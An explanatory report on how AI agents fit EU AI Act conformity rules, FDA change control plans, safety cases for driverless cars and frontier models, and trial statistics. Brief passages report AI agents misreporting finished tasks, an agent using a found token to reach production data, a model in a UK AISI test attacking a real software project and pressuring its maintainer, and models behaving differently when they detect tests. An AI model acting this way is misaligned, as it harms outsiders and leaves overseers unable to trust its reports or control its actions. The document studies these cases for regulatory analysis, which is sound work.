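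## Product certification under the EU AI Act and US medical device law

Under data protection law, an organisation has to review its assessment when its use of personal data changes. Product safety law places a similar duty on manufacturers, who must show that a product is safe before they sell it and again if they make an important change to it. The EU's AI Act applies this approach to high-risk AI systems, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies it to medical devices.

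### Conformity assessment

Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. An outside body assesses AI in regulated products such as medical devices. But *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) points out that most providers of stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, will assess their own compliance.

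The assessment covers the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quote the Act, which defines this as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation count as evidence of its intent.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Suppose this system is an agent that can read applications, check references, book interviews and email applicants. The vendor tests it, documents the results, signs a declaration of conformity and registers it in an EU database. The retailer and its applicants can then trust that the product in use is the one the vendor assessed, but not that every ranking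 is right.

### When a change requires a new assessment

The guarantee would not last if providers could freely alter a system after assessing it. Article 3(23) of the Act therefore defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects either compliance with the high-risk requirements or the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. If the retailer makes the change, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

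In Schnurr's example, the retailer's HR department starts using the system to choose existing employees for promotion. It adds attendance records and a feature that analyses videos of candidates. This is probably a substantial modification, because the purpose, the data and the functions have all changed. *Update Opacity* (2026) includes a less visible change of purpose, from "decision support" to "automated decision". The retailer could make that change without changing the software, by no longer having a manager read the rankings.

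Schnurr considers three other cases ambiguous. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies or adjust the scoring weights through a settings page the vendor provides, or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. The answer in each case depends partly on what the first assessment covered.

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a change to a system that keeps learning after sale is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it. Providers can therefore decide at the first assessment which later changes to cover. A vendor that tests a wide range of scoring weights will pay more for that assessment, but its customers can then adjust the weights within that range without triggering another.

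### Tool choice, learning and drift

These rules were written for changes that somebody makes to a system. Nannini and colleagues consider how the rules apply to an agent whose behaviour varies by itself, and reach different answers for tool choice, continued learning and emergent drift.

Choosing tools from a documented catalogue is not a substantial modification, provided the provider foresaw this behaviour, tested it and assessed its risks. The same applies to using information from earlier in a session or looking up documents, because neither changes the model or the system's design. The recruitment agent can check references before reading applications on one day and after reading them on another, and still be the product that the vendor assessed.

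This is sensible, because otherwise every run might need its own assessment. But it also means the guarantee can hold without protecting anyone. Suppose the agent reads a confidential reference and quotes it in an email to the applicant, and the vendor never tested that combination of actions. The product has not changed, so the retailer is still using the one that was assessed. The vendor might have breached its duty to manage foreseeable risks, but the rules on modification don't apply.

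Continued learning is different because it can change the model. If the recruitment agent adjusts its model's weights after each hiring decision, the change may count as a substantial modification unless the vendor planned for it under Article 43(4). Schnurr adds that planned learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. For example, the vendor might document that the agent will retrain monthly and that its error rate will stay below a stated figure. If the rate rose above that figure, the exemption might no longer apply.

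Nannini and colleagues consider emergent drift the hardest case. An agent may find new ways to use its tools, combine them to do work outside its documented scope, or build up a memory that gradually changes its behaviour. Suppose the recruitment agent keeps notes on which applicants managers hired. Over six months, the notes lead it to favour people who live near the shop, which happens to disadvantage one ethnic group. Nobody retrained the model or changed a setting, but the agent no longer treats applicants as it did in the vendor's tests.

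### The Blue Guide's test for modified software

The AI Act takes the idea of substantial modification from general EU product law, which the European Commission explains in a non-binding handbook called the Blue Guide. Under the guide, a software change makes a product legally new if it meets three conditions:

- It alters the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not anticipate.
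- It changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.
- Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

Whoever made the modification then takes on the manufacturer's duties.

The test works well for a conventional update. When a lift manufacturer releases software that makes its lifts travel faster, the release has a date, engineers can compare the risks before and after, and the manufacturer is clearly responsible.

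It is much harder to apply to the recruitment agent's notes. The agent's performance changed over hundreds of small steps, so the vendor can't easily say when the risk increased. The same copy ran throughout, with no new release. It is also unclear who made the modification, because the agent wrote the notes while working for the retailer on the vendor's software. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch between discrete product changes and continuous adaptation the "deepest structural tension" in the current rules.

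The definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) of the Act covers a change after a system goes on the market, even without a new release. The drift in the notes could qualify, because the vendor did not plan it and it affects compliance. The vendor would still have to notice the drift and decide when it had become substantial.

For ordinary updates, Schnurr suggests that regulators could require a periodic check of whether a series of small changes, each harmless by itself, has added up to a substantial modification. This would also help here. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared, and they would benefit from the paper's advice to leave routine updates alone. But Schnurr acknowledges that the periodic check would add to their work. It would also catch drift only at the next review,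 by which time the recruitment agent might have ranked thousands of people.

### Deciding whether it is still the same system

A vendor also needs a standard for deciding whether an agent is still the system it assessed. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the AI Act relies on such judgements without fully explaining how to make them. In one example, a provider retrains a hospital's triage system every night for about a month during an outbreak of respiratory disease. The provider also adds fairness constraints and a new type of explanation. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

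Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if it has the same function, must meet the same requirements for working properly, and meets them to the same degree. The new constraints and explanations altered the triage system's requirements, so it fails this test unless the provider had planned the changes.

This standard suits agents in one respect, because it doesn't depend on the steps an agent takes. The recruitment agent could use its tools in a different order every day and remain the same system if it ranked applicants equally well. But "the same degree" is too strict to apply literally, since an agent's measured performance will vary a little between tests. A regulator would have to decide how much variation to allow.

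Ferrario also points out that the Act has no test of its own for whether two copies of a system are the same at a given moment. This matters for agents with memory, because each copy builds up its own notes. If the vendor sells its recruitment agent to twelve retailers, after a year it could have one conformity assessment and twelve agents that behave differently, and monitoring one would reveal little about the others.

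### Snapshots, thresholds and logs

Nannini and colleagues propose treating an agent's changing state as a series of versions. At set intervals, the provider saves a snapshot of the agent's tool catalogue, its memory and the policies that govern it. The provider also continuously compares the agent's behaviour with the results of the conformity assessment. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the provider reassesses the agent, using a written procedure to decide whether the change is a substantial modification. Logs, which Article 12 of the Act requires, help the provider reconstruct what happened.

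For the recruitment agent, the vendor might keep 1,000 invented applications as a standard test. Suppose in January the agent shortlists two ethnic groups at rates 2 percentage points apart, and the vendor sets the threshold at 5 points. In July the gap reaches 7 points. The vendor can then run the test several times with January's memory and several times with July's. If the gap appears only with July's memory, the notes in that memory are probably the cause. If it appears about as often with both, the cause is probably random variation or some other change.

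To make the comparison, the vendor must restore January's conditions exactly, which may be impossible if the company supplying the language model has withdrawn the version used then. The vendor also needs access to the memory of the agent, which runs inside the retailer's business and holds personal data about applicants. The thresholds cover only what the vendor chose to measure, so if it had never compared ethnic groups, the agent could have kept favouring local applicants without setting off an alarm.

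The logs have to record more than the agent's own reports. Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported completing tasks when the system's state showed otherwise. If the recruitment agent reports that it invited an applicant to interview, the log should show whether the email system sent the invitation.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift cannot be traced cannot meet the Act's requirements. A provider that can't tell whether its agent is still within the limits that were assessed can't show that it remains accurate or that people can oversee it effectively. The argument is convincing, but it applies only to some agents. If a provider erased the agent's memory after each task, fixed its tool catalogue and kept the same version of the model, the agent might still take unexpected paths, but it would have far fewer ways to drift.

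The proposed remedy is also largely untested. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that providers don't yet have established methods for evaluating drift in multi-agent systems. They describe defining the limits of acceptable behaviour for an agent with many tools as an unsolved engineering problem. A provider could follow their procedure carefully and still choose thresholds that reveal little about the risks.

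### When the duties apply

In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues described their conclusion as the current legal position because the high-risk requirements were due to apply from August. They also reported that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, supported a delay. When Schnurr wrote in June, the two institutions had agreed on the delay but not formally adopted it.

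The delay became law through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, took effect three days later.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, education and credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
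| AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Until December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk requirements therefore don't prevent a vendor from selling a recruitment agent with untraceable drift, although data protection law still applies. Nannini and colleagues' conclusion applies after that date.

The rules for medical agents could change again before 2028. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify EU medical device law and amend the AI Act's list of product safety laws. That list helps determine how the Act applies to AI in medical devices.

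Providers also lack official guidance on agents. Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had published nothing on autonomous tool use or on behaviour that changes during operation, and that in its published answers the office described its views on agents as "only preliminary". In June the office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to Schnurr, who wants them to include examples of changes that do and don't qualify, as existing EU guidance on medical software does.

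### The exhaustive inventory

Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's most basic task is to compile an "exhaustive inventory" of its agent's external actions, the data the agent handles, the systems it connects to and the people it can affect. The inventory's main purpose is to identify which laws apply. For example, an agent that reads customer records falls under data protection law, while one that repairs control systems at an energy company also falls under EU cybersecurity rules for essential services.

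Nannini and colleagues also accept that an agent has too many possible paths to test them all. The two positions are compatible only if the inventory is written in fairly general terms.

| Level of description | Example for the recruitment agent | Can the vendor list it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Connected systems | Applicant database, calendar, email server | Yes, if the agent can't connect to anything else |
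| Types of action | Read an application, book an interview, send an email | Yes for narrow tools, but an entry such as "run code" excludes very little |
| People affected | Applicants, referees, managers | By group, but not by name |
| Arguments | Which applicant receives an email, and what it says | Only as limits, such as "current applicants only" |
| Sequences | Read a reference, search the web for the referee, lower the applicant's score | No, apart from a few that the vendor requires or forbids |

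Nannini and colleagues' method works in practice at the upper levels of the table. The provider checks whether each tool in the catalogue handles personal data, connects to a product covered by EU data-sharing rules, publishes on an online platform or operates in a regulated sector. A provider could check six tools in an afternoon, and the results would usually show which laws to examine.

The inventory would show less about whether the agent will comply with those laws. Its single entry for "search the web" covers looking up both the address of an applicant's former employer and the applicant's medical history. The entry correctly lists data protection law as applicable, but whether the agent breaks that law depends on what it searches for.

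Even the upper levels can go out of date if an agent finds new tools while it works. Article 25(4) of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the suppliers of its tools and components. Nannini and colleagues point out that a provider can't have an agreement with a supplier that the agent discovers during a run. They conclude that the conformity assessment may then describe a catalogue that is already out of date. The inventory can be exhaustive only if something outside the agent prevents it from using unlisted tools.

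Nannini and colleagues suggest a hierarchy for actions that nobody listed individually. The provider lists the areas the agent works in, the business processes in each area and the types of decision in each process. When the agent proposes an action, software assigns it to one of these types and applies the corresponding level of human oversight. Rejecting a particular person, for example, would be an instance of the type "reject an applicant". Current information, such as the model's uncertainty, could raise the level of oversight for that instance.

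The software has to recognise what each action is, as it does when sorting actions for human approval. An email to a job applicant with the line "we will keep your details on file" is probably a rejection, but the agent's tool call will show only that it is sending an email. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that no existing system provides the oversight of individual actions that they think the Act requires.

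### Agents without a clear intended purpose

The inventory and the conformity assessment both start from a known purpose, which many agents don't have. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. The HR staff use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates, although the company didn't buy it for recruitment. If the assistant can also plan and use tools, it might begin to contribute to hiring decisions without anyone deciding that it should.

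Under Article 25(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, anyone who makes an AI system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider. Schnurr considers this rule poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from an agent's own behaviour, because no person has decided to change anything. A general-purpose agent also usually has no earlier conformity assessment against which to measure the change.

The Commission's draft guidelines close part of this gap by taking into account how the provider presents its product. If the provider advertises an agent as suitable for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing encourages those uses. The provider of a general assistant would therefore have to clearly exclude recruitment throughout its materials or accept the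 duties of a high-risk provider.

The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and they don't settle who is responsible if an agent drifts into recruitment despite a clear exclusion. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to back up such exclusions with technical restrictions. For example, the provider could stop the assistant from connecting to recruitment databases, though the HR staff could still paste a CV into it.

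Osmond and Jego, who criticised the Act's reliance on a fixed purpose, also object to how it divides responsibility between providers and deployers. They argue that if a deployer takes a freely available language model, adds software that runs it as an agent, and connects it to a live database, the Act gives no clear way to decide who is liable for what the combination does. They overstate the problem for high-risk uses, since a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. Their objection is stronger when the system was not meant for such a use, or when several companies each supplied a component and none planned the behaviour that caused harm.

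Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the difficulty extends to the Act's institutions. The Act relies heavily on providers to regulate themselves and divides enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office. Gardhouse and colleagues think this arrangement suits systems whose risks stay fairly stable after deployment, but consider occasional oversight inadequate for agents. They also doubt that governments have enough technical staff to supervise agents.

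Anthropic's experiments with an agent that ran an office vending machine show how much performance can vary. After improvements to the model and its supervision, the agent did much better at Anthropic's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Running a vending machine is not a high-risk use, and nobody carried out a conformity assessment. But a provider that tested the agent only at Anthropic's offices could truthfully have reported good results for the intended purpose of "running an office vending machine". A more detailed description of the conditions of use would have helped only if the provider had known which differences between the offices mattered.

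### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The FDA authorises medical devices for a stated intended use, and manufacturers normally need a new authorisation before making a significant change. This was awkward for AI devices, which manufacturers may want to retrain several times a year. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

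A plan has three parts. The description of modifications specifies what the manufacturer intends to change. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, and what results the device must achieve. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control those risks.

Suppose a company sells software that detects possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software with images from new types of scanner, and the protocol might require the new version to detect at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. Under the plan, the company can release the new version without another application only if it meets that threshold, passes the other tests and otherwise follows the plan. The company can't use a plan to give the software a new intended use, such as detecting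 tumours.

Article 43(4) of the AI Act similarly exempts changes that the manufacturer described and assessed beforehand. A hospital example from Schnurr shows a limitation of this approach. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and two others use its score, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and the other to decide when to alert ward staff. The provider of the first system recalibrates it under a change control plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The other two systems now receive scores that mean something slightly different from the scores they were tested on. The ward system might miss a deteriorating patient even though nobody has modified it and the first provider has followed its plan.

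A manufacturer could use a change control plan to replace a medical agent's language model or add a database of drug interactions, specifying in advance the tests that the new version must pass. But the plan lists only changes to the device, and an agent can cause harm without any such change. For example, it could consult the approved database, misread a warning and cancel a patient's prescription, even if the manufacturer had followed the plan exactly.

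Drift is also hard to fit into the plan, because a manufacturer is supposed to test a modification before releasing it, and an agent's memory can affect its behaviour immediately. The manufacturer could solve this by having the agent collect notes for a month without using them, then testing the batch before releasing it as a new version. This would turn continuous drift into a series of updates that both the FDA's plan and the Blue Guide can accommodate. Hospitals would have to accept that an agent corrected on the first of the month might repeat its mistake until the next release.

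The FDA's 2024 guidance has no separate rules for agents that choose their own tools. In November 2024, an FDA advisory committee discussed medical devices based on generative AI, but its advice does not bind the agency or cover how manufacturers can get an agent authorised. A manufacturer would have to define the agent's intended use narrowly enough to test, then persuade the FDA that the tests covered the actions the agent was likely to choose.

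## Safety cases for driverless cars and frontier AI models

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A manufacturer can use one to persuade a regulator that its product is safe. The developer chooses the argument and has to make it convincing, whereas in a conformity assessment the law lists the requirements. Nuclear and railway operators used safety cases long before AI developers did. California now requires companies that test driverless cars to describe their safety cases, and researchers have proposed them for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

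### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle around a fixed loop in a business park. Its main claim is that the shuttle is safe enough to carry passengers on this loop at up to 10 miles per hour, in daylight and dry weather. The company divides this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The shuttle stops for people in its way | 2,000 track tests with dummies, including child-sized ones |
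| It stops safely if a part fails | Tests that disable each sensor and brake circuit in turn |
| It runs only in daylight and dry weather | Software that blocks departure in other conditions, and 200 attempts to start it in the dark or rain |
| The company has found the hazards that matter | A hazard list, and three months of supervised driving that revealed no new type of hazard |

A reviewer could object that the dummies don't move like children, which would weaken the evidence for one sub-claim. Another reviewer might point out that standing passengers could fall when the shuttle brakes. The main claim could then be false even if all the evidence were sound, because the list of hazards left this one out.

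A safety case guarantees that someone has given a reason for believing each identified hazard is under control, and that others can check the reasoning. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s 2026 rules, *Order to Adopt*, require a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies need only describe how the evidence supports the case, since the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. Outsiders therefore rely partly on the company's own account.

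### Hazard lists and operational design domains

The advance list in a driverless car's safety case mainly covers likely hazards and the operational design domain. This domain is the set of conditions in which the developer designed the system to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day.

A narrow domain shortens the hazard list. The shuttle company needs no argument about headlights because the shuttle never runs at night. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has a far larger domain. In November 2025, the DMV approved an expansion to more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* to another California regulator.

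New hazards can still appear inside an approved domain, such as a road flooded by a storm or a lane closed overnight by a crew. Waymo disclosed to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees US vehicle recalls, that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

In those cars, every part worked as designed, but the design couldn't cope with the situation. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards of this kind. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer reduces the risk in the known hazardous scenarios, then uses simulation and road testing to look for unknown ones. It has to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but not that it found every hazardous scenario. California's rules use similar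 language and suggest that companies explain how their testing covers "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios".

A developer can't count the scenarios it hasn't thought of, so it has to estimate how many remain from how often new ones turn up. If one 100,000-mile stretch of testing reveals forty new types of hazard and the next reveals ten, fewer probably remain than if the second had also revealed forty. But a hazard that occurs once in 50 million miles would probably not appear in either stretch.

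UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, adds two safeguards. It lists many things that have gone wrong or might, and the developer has to address them or explain why they don't apply. It also ties claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds after release. For the shuttle, an indicator might be how often per 1,000 miles it brakes later than it should. If the figure exceeds the limit, the company has to repair its safety argument, even if the shuttle hasn't hit anyone.

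The DMV likewise expects developers to refine a safety case throughout a system's life. As with certified products, some changes require a new assessment. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) identifies seven such changes, including a change to the days of operation.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times in April and May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven drove between the cones that marked a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

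Waymo stopped freeway driving and updated the software. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company resumed freeway trips on 25 June, and by 29 June all 3,871 affected vehicles had the update.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic.

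The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets. It also filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. The company said there had been no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

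The autumn incidents involved a hazard that was already listed, so a longer hazard list would not have prevented them. Waymo had known about construction zones since April at the latest, had written software to deal with them and had judged it good enough to resume service. The claim that the software now handled them was false. The May incidents suggest that this kind of failure can happen when a car responds sensibly to one listed hazard by driving into another. Testing each hazard separately could miss this, much as approving each of an agent's tools separately misses harmful combinations.

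School buses may be another example. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus but set off again too early (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix failed, and most of the violations under investigation happened after the fix.

### Waymo's crash statistics

Waymo has good evidence that its cars are safer overall than human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's estimate that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Given the 82% reduction, that works out to about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. The comparison covers about 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

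These are company figures, but an independent study also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

The crash statistics support a claim about average harm, while a scenario argument is meant to show that the car behaves safely in each hazardous situation the developer has identified. The closed-lane incidents disproved part of Waymo's scenario argument without affecting the statistical one, because a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything doesn't add to the crash count. Waymo's researchers also compare crashes by type. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, uses eleven groups, and an entry into a closed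 lane without a crash wouldn't appear in any of them.

The statistics are also weak evidence about freeways. Waymo said in an earlier edition of its safety data that its human benchmarks were for surface streets, not freeways. The autumn incidents happened after the period the latest figures cover.

Eleven entries without a collision also do not show that entering a closed lane is fairly safe. Even if each entry had a one in ten chance of causing a collision, all eleven would avoid one about 31% of the time.

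The DMV's legal test looks at particular conditions, not averages. Its rules define an "imminent hazard" as an operating condition that has a substantial likelihood of causing severe injury if it continues while officials investigate. The DMV decided that repeated entries into zones where people were working met that test. Waymo could reply that a ban sends some passengers back to human drivers, who may crash more often. That objection is serious, but Waymo would need freeway data to support it.

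Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that before lifting the ban, the DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo therefore has to fix the scenario argument. Its cars can still use surface streets because the DMV was able to remove only freeways from the permitted domain.

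### Why agents are harder than cars

A driverless car meets an endless variety of situations, but it can do little more than steer, accelerate, brake and signal. Its developer can state most of what safe driving requires in terms of where the car is and what it might hit. If the car can't continue, it can usually come to a stable stop, which the DMV's rules call a "minimal risk condition".

An agent also meets an endless variety of situations, and a general-purpose tool such as a command line makes its actions open-ended. The developer therefore can't go through a short set of controls and explain how each one might cause harm. Stopping may not be safe either, since an agent that halts halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable.

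The boundary of an agent's domain is also less reliable. An agent approved only for a test environment may still be able to reach other systems. The PocketOS agent, for example, reached production data with a token it found in a file.

The statistical argument would also be harder to make. Police and insurers record road crashes, so Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers. There is no comparable count of how often office workers delete a database or email a confidential file to the wrong person.

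### Inability arguments

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) proposed ways to argue that an advanced AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The simplest, an inability argument, is that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it or someone using it tried to.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) outlines a safety case for the risk of cyberattacks. The developer first describes how a model could contribute to serious harm, for example by helping an unskilled criminal break into a company's network. It then chooses proxy tasks, such as finding a flaw in a practice system, that require the same skills but are easier to test. Evaluators give the model suitable tools and try hard to get its best performance. If the model still fails, the developer argues that it couldn't carry out the real attack.

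For agents, this argument has an important advantage over a list of approved actions. If a model can't break into the network by any route, nobody needs to predict which tools it will choose or in what order. The developer only has to list the harmful outcomes and the skills they require.

However, the argument depends on the quality of its proxy tasks. A model might fail a test because the evaluators gave it poor instructions or too little time, and a user might later get it to succeed. The developer might also have left out a kind of harm altogether, such as an agent deleting its owner's files, which it may be able to do even if it can't break into a bank.

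Inability arguments about cyberattacks mostly no longer work for the strongest models, as the reported warning behind the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models suggests. A developer can still make the argument for a weak model, or for a skill that models lack, but it no longer holds once models acquire that skill.

### Dynamic safety cases and later arguments

Cârlan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed a way to notice when a safety argument goes out of date. They borrowed performance indicators from UL 4600 and linked them to individual claims, so that software can flag a claim when its evidence changes. They demonstrated this on the cyberattack template.

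Suppose a developer claims that its model can't complete a difficult hacking exercise because its success rate is 2%, below the limit of 10%. A user then publishes a tool that raises the rate to 15%. The system flags the claim and every higher-level claim that depends on it, and the developer has to find a new argument or restrict the model. Without a link between the success rate and these claims, the safety case might go unchanged for months.

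Like the thresholds proposed for the recruitment agent, these indicators cover only what the developer chose to measure. Waymo had already identified closed lanes as a hazard, so an indicator that counted entries into them could have alerted the company without a collision. But an agent that does something nobody considered might leave every indicator unchanged.

Later work has tried to replace or extend the simple argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models had the skills to get around oversight and to understand their own circumstances. A model without those skills probably couldn't pursue a hidden aim unnoticed, whatever its other abilities. The models they tested did not show worrying levels of either skill, but this argument will also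 stop holding as models improve.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) instead assumes that a hypothetical model has dangerous abilities. The developer argues that its safeguards make misuse too difficult. Testers measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer uses the result to estimate how many people would succeed. The developer can update this estimate while the model is in use. The argument addresses users who intend harm, but an agent can also take a harmful step when its user asked for something innocent.

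Developers can also base a safety case on how a model tends to behave. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model was very low, partly because tests had not revealed consistent dangerous goals. The company published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Arguments like these can cover actions that nobody listed, provided the model behaves elsewhere much as it does in tests.

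The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) brings part of the safety-case approach into regulation. Companies that sign it must explain why they consider a model's most serious risks acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Regulators can then watch for those conditions, but the statement doesn't cover any that the company did not foresee.

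### The AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

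The test plan did not cover an attack on an outsider. Internet access was a single item in the set-up, but it allowed far more actions than the evaluators had considered. Inability arguments rely on evidence from tests like this one, so evaluators may need a safety case for the test itself, particularly when they have switched off safeguards to see what a model can do.

The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. A safety case could therefore include good evidence that a model recognises harm, and its conclusion that the model will avoid causing harm could still be false.

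Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested. If they behaved better because they detected the test, the lower attack rate might not carry over to real work.

### What clean trials can prove

A developer might avoid predicting individual actions by running the agent many times and counting its failures. If each trial independently has the same probability *p* of failure, the probability that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest failure rate consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. For large *n*, that value is about 3/*n*, which gives the 1% limit for the city council's 300 clean test runs.

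After 10,000 clean trials, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, but if the agent takes 10 million actions a day, a rate at this upper limit would mean 3,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million clean trials. A single failure among the original 10,000 would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000.

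The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than a US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars have now driven about that far in total, but they used several versions of the software and drove largely on streets where closed freeway lanes don't occur.

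The formula also gives all failures equal weight. For an office agent, 3,000 failures might all be wrongly formatted dates, or they might include the deletion of a customer database. A developer would have to count serious failures separately, and the rarest would need the most trials.

As in the council's case, the trials also have to resemble actual use. Evaluators who run 100 tasks 100 times each get 10,000 results but learn little about other tasks. If they had tested Mythos 5 only in a sealed environment with invented targets, it could not have attacked a real project, however many trials they ran.

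Attackers make the problem worse because they don't choose inputs at random. If an agent mishandles one email in a million, that rate might be acceptable in ordinary use, and 10,000 trials would probably not reveal the failure. But an attacker who finds the wording that causes it can send the same email to every company that uses the agent.

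## The US market access rule, which limits trades without listing them

Long before AI agents existed, stock markets had to deal with software that chooses its own actions. A trading algorithm decides what to buy and sell while it runs and may send thousands of orders a minute, so nobody can list them in advance. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted a rule that limits the total value of the orders.

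### What the rule requires

Most investors can't send orders straight to an exchange, so they have to go through a broker that can. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, for firms with this direct access and brokers that let customers use it to trade for themselves.

The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker to have controls that reject certain orders before they reach the market. The controls must reject any order that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is outside set limits or they seem to duplicate other orders.

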